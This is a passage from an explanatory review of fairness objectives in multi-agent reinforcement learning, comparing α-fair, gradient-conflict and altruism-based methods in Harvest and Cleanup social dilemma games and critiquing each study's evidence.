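Suppose one group of five agents has returns of (120, 120, 120, 30, 10), with three eaters and two agents that mostly clean. In another group, every agent has a return of 60. The first group collects 400 apples and the second 300. Scores at different values of α are in different units, so the table lists the return that would give each score if every agent received the same amount.

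| α | (120, 120, 120, 30, 10) | (60, 60, 60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 60 |
| 2 | 32 | 60 |
| Very large | 10 | 60 |

The group with the larger total scores higher when α is below about 0.83, and the equal group scores higher above that value. If the poorest agent in the first group had a return of zero, that group's score would be minus infinity for any α of 1 or more, so algorithms add a small constant to each return.

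A group is trained to maximise the total only when α = 0, so with perfect learning no other value could produce more apples. If a group trained on a fairer objective collects more than a sum-trained group, the sum-trained group must have failed to maximise its own reward.

The logarithmic form can also make cooperation easier to sustain. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, analysed two-player dilemmas in which each player maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a times the logarithm of its partner's. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation once a reaches

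(ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S).

With T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, the logarithmic threshold is 0.26, compared with (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 for ordinary payoffs. The logarithmic threshold is always lower because logarithms shrink the defector's gain and magnify the victim's loss. However, a low threshold only means that cooperation is stable once players reach it, and learners may still fail to do so.

### α-fair learning, one agent at a time

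Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Harvest and Cleanup with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They adapted two algorithms for cooperative games, HATRPO and HAPPO, in which agents update their policies one after another, each taking account of the changes that the agents before it have just made.

The fair versions repeat four steps:

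1. The agents play, and a separate network for each agent learns to predict that agent's return.
2. The algorithm estimates each agent's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the agent will do than predicted after the actions that the whole group has just taken.
3. It divides each advantage by a number that grows with the agent's predicted return, then adds up the results.
4. It puts the agents in a random order. Each one in turn makes actions that led to a high weighted sum more likely, within a limit on how far its policy can move.

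The weighted sum in the third step is

A = Σⱼ Aⱼ / (ν + Vⱼ)^α,

where Aⱼ is agent j's advantage, Vⱼ is its predicted return from the start of the episode and ν is a constant, set to 0.1. Every agent learns from the same sum, so this is still a team objective and credit assignment is still a problem. Because Vⱼ is an average over possible episodes, the objective also accepts unequal shares within an episode, provided that chance decides afresh each time which agent does well.

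Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method never lowers the group's objective and that any policies it converges to form a Nash equilibrium. Those policies may not be the best ones, as in the stag hunt.

The experiments used *SocialJax* versions of the two games with 500-step episodes. The comparison algorithms were HATRPO and HAPPO with the summed reward, and FMAPPO, a PPO variant that maximises the sum of logarithms, from the February paper on altruism.

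In Harvest, the fair groups collected slightly more apples than the sum-trained groups and divided them more equally. Apples lasted until the end of the episode under every objective, so the sum-trained groups did not collect less because they ran out. FMAPPO matched the fair version of HATRPO in both total apples collected and equality. FMAPPO collected more than the fair version of HAPPO but divided the apples less equally.

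In Cleanup, higher values of α again produced more equal shares, but the fair groups' advantage in apples was minimal. FMAPPO appeared to do better than both new algorithms. Groups fired the cleaning beam about 200 times per episode whatever their objective, which suggests that fairness affected how the apples were divided more than how much the group cleaned.

Fairness therefore did not reduce the number of apples collected in this study and may have raised it slightly, though the evidence for an increase is weak. Xu and colleagues give the totals only as learning curves, and report neither the number of agents nor the number of training runs. The shaded bands around the curves show how much each result fluctuated over a stretch of training, not whether a small lead would recur in a new run.

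Training became unstable when α was above 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and one agent eats an apple every ten steps, so its predicted return is about 10. If another agent has learned nothing and has a predicted return of 0, its advantage counts 101^α times as much as the first agent's, which is about 10 times at α = 0.5, 101 times at α = 1 and more than 1,000 times at α = 1.5. One unsuccessful agent can therefore dominate the group's training signal, and if it is also exploring badly, all the agents learn from noise. At α = 1.5, the fair version of HAPPO had large drops in the number of apples collected in Cleanup.

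The fairest comparison with the sum-trained baseline is HATRPO in Harvest, where every version had the same published settings. HATRPO also limits the size of each policy change directly, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant makes no difference. Reward scale therefore can't explain the results, although it could have explained some of the earlier differences between sums and means. But with HAPPO in Harvest, the versions with α at 1 and 1.5 had a higher learning rate than the baseline.

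The fair versions could also have benefited from predicting each agent's return separately, which may be easier to learn than predicting only the common reward, as standard HATRPO does. Running the new algorithms with α = 0 would have tested this, because the objective would then be the plain sum.

The method also requires positive rewards, so it does not apply directly to versions of the games in which an agent hit by a beam loses 50 points.

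### When an agent's interest conflicts with the group's

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, let each agent learn from two objectives, its own return and the group's average return. For each objective, the agent calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change its network's parameters to raise that objective fastest. Their method, FCGrad, then chooses between three updates:

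- If the two gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted average of them, with weight β on the group's.
- If they conflict and the agent expects to earn no more than the group's average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would lower the average.
- If they conflict and the agent expects to earn more than the average, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would lower its own return.

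Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient of the agent's own return is (2, −1), and the gradient of the group's average return is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. A poorer agent moves in the direction (2, 0), which raises its own return and, for a small enough step, doesn't change the average. A richer agent moves in the direction (0.4, 0.8), which raises the average without changing its own return.

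A cleaner with few apples can therefore learn to eat some that another agent would have eaten, since the average stays the same. The method makes returns more equal through such transfers, in which the other agents lose exactly what the cleaner gains. Kim and Sycara prove that an agent's own update lowers neither its return nor the group's average, and suggest that every agent's return therefore improves. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because an update that raises one agent's return without changing the average must lower another's.

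They also prove that each agent's return converges to the average as long as conflicts keep recurring. They acknowledge that this may not happen in practice, partly because the choice of β affects how often conflicts arise.

The experiments trained four agents with independent PPO in modified *SocialJax* games, with four training runs per method. Each agent always started in the same place. In Cleanup, two agents started near the waste and two near the orchard. In Harvest, two started near the apples and two further away. Fixed starting places give agents a practical reason to specialise, because those near the waste can begin cleaning without a long walk.

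The table shows equality, converted from the published Gini coefficients.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own return | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group's average return | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average of both gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| FCGrad | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The team-reward agents were trained on the group's average return. In Cleanup, one of them took most of the apples and another spent most of its time cleaning. Their equality score was 0.44, lower than if two of the four agents had split all the reward equally and the other two had received nothing. The FCGrad groups had a similar average return but shared it more fairly, and their worst-off agent ate more than the worst-off agent under any other method. In Harvest, the FCGrad groups had a higher average return, geometric mean and lowest return than the team-reward groups.

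Much of the improvement in Cleanup may have come from partial sharing rather than from the conflict rule. With the β of 0.7 used in Cleanup, an agent's own apple counts as 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475 in the weighted average and a partner's as 0.7/4 = 0.175. The resulting sharing ratio of 0.37 is within the range where the *SocialJax* groups collected more than they did under a full team reward. This simple weighting produced 87% of the gain in equality from the team-reward groups to the FCGrad groups. In Harvest, where β was 0.8 and the sharing ratio 0.5, it produced 40% of the gain, so the conflict rule seems to have mattered more there.

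Kim and Sycara tuned the team-reward baseline less carefully than FCGrad. They set β separately for each game. In Harvest they compared several values and got the best results between 0.7 and 0.8, but they describe no similar search for the team-reward learners. The weighted average is a fairer comparison because it used the same β and the same network, which predicts the agent's own return and the group's separately.

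Equal returns lowered the total in one of the games they tried, a version of a two-player coin game in which 15 of every 16 coins are green and the rest are red. Any coin is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. If each agent takes only its own colour, 16 coins give the green agent 15 points and the red agent 1. For equal returns, the red agent has to take 3.5 green coins on average, which leaves both with 4.5 points and reduces the total from 16 to 9. In Harvest and Cleanup, an apple is worth 1 point to whoever eats it, so passing one to a poorer agent doesn't directly reduce the total. Any loss has to come from extra walking, worse timing or poorer upkeep of the resource.

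In *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, a forerunner of FCGrad, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also combined each agent's own gradient with the group's. They summed the two and added a term for how the group's gradient changes nearby, which steers learning towards stable solutions for the group. In Cleanup, groups of five reached an average total of 105, about 56% more than the next best method, with equality of 0.96.

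Those figures don't isolate the effect of the new update rule, because the method's collective objective also included a term for how rewards were divided. The researchers also chose the strength of the adjustment from four values by comparing totals in the same games, with three runs each. When Kim and Sycara tried the method in their own version of Cleanup, it had trouble learning, although its equality of 0.67 was still higher than that of the team-reward groups.

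### Two cleaners instead of one

In 2022, Wei and colleagues combined altruism and fairness in experiments with pairs of agents. One coefficient sets how much an agent values its own reward compared with its partner's, and another sets how strongly it prefers equal rewards. Each agent learns separately, so the two can have different objectives, unlike agents in the α-fair groups.

Two baselines in the study use the same learning algorithm, A2C, with simpler rewards. IAC-e rewards each agent for its own apples. IAC-u gives both agents the average of their rewards, so it is the team-reward baseline. The table compares IAC-u with the combined preference in the version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Results are averages over ten runs.

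| | Team reward (IAC-u) | Altruism and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per episode | 180 | 310 |
| Equality of apples | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Cleaning actions per step, both agents | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Equality of cleaning | 0 | 0.74 |
| Apples per cleaning action | 0.64 | 1.03 |

Every team-reward pair split into one cleaner and one harvester, and these pairs collected 42% fewer apples than pairs that shared the work. With two agents, this study's equality measure is one minus the ratio of the gap between their returns to their total return. The averages in the table therefore correspond to about 175 apples for the harvester and 5 for the cleaner in a specialised pair, and about 190 and 120 in a pair that shared the work, so even the harvesters would probably have been better off sharing.

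The specialised pairs cleaned almost as much, so their lower total probably came from a dirtier river. Under Hughes and colleagues' growth rule, apples grow at a quarter of the full rate when the river is 24% polluted and at three quarters when it is 8% polluted. Maintaining either level takes the same amount of cleaning, but the cleaner river produces three times as many apples.

To reduce the river's pollution to 8%, agents must for a time clean faster than new pollution appears. A single agent whose beam fails half the time has little spare capacity for this. Two agents can clean together until the river is in good condition, then both go to the orchard. If one agent always harvests, the other has to clean alone, even while the harvester is waiting for apples.

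Having only one harvester may also have limited the total. An unpicked apple takes up a cell where another could grow, so a second harvester can speed up production when apples are plentiful.

The results with a reliable beam fit this explanation. Four of the ten pairs with the combined preference split into a cleaner and a harvester when the beam always worked, compared with one of ten when it was unreliable. With a reliable beam, one agent has more spare capacity, and a second cleaner adds less.

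The team-reward pairs did not maximize their own objective, since sharing the work would have raised their reward by about 72%. But a harvester that tries cleaning loses apples immediately, and the benefit comes only after it has cleaned for some time. As each agent gets better at its own job, it loses even more by switching.

Wei and colleagues used the same tuned learning rate for every method, but they also searched for the two coefficients of the new preference, which gave the new method more chances to do well. This extra tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference in Cleanup, where the gap is large and the roles were the same in all ten team-reward runs.

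Their Harvest result is weaker because it rests on a single training run per method. Pairs with the combined preference collected 720 apples, 24% more than team-reward pairs, and equality was 0.96 instead of 0.88. Fairness may not have caused the extra apples. Moderate changes to the fairness coefficient made no significant difference in Harvest in groups of five. In pairs, making agents value their own reward less prevented the decline that more selfish pairs suffered during training.

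The loss from specialisation in Cleanup may also occur only in pairs, where dividing the work leaves just one agent at the river. In a group of five, two agents can clean full-time while three harvest apples. Mohamed and colleagues' most productive groups of five divided the work roughly this way and collected more apples than the groups that shared the cleaning evenly.
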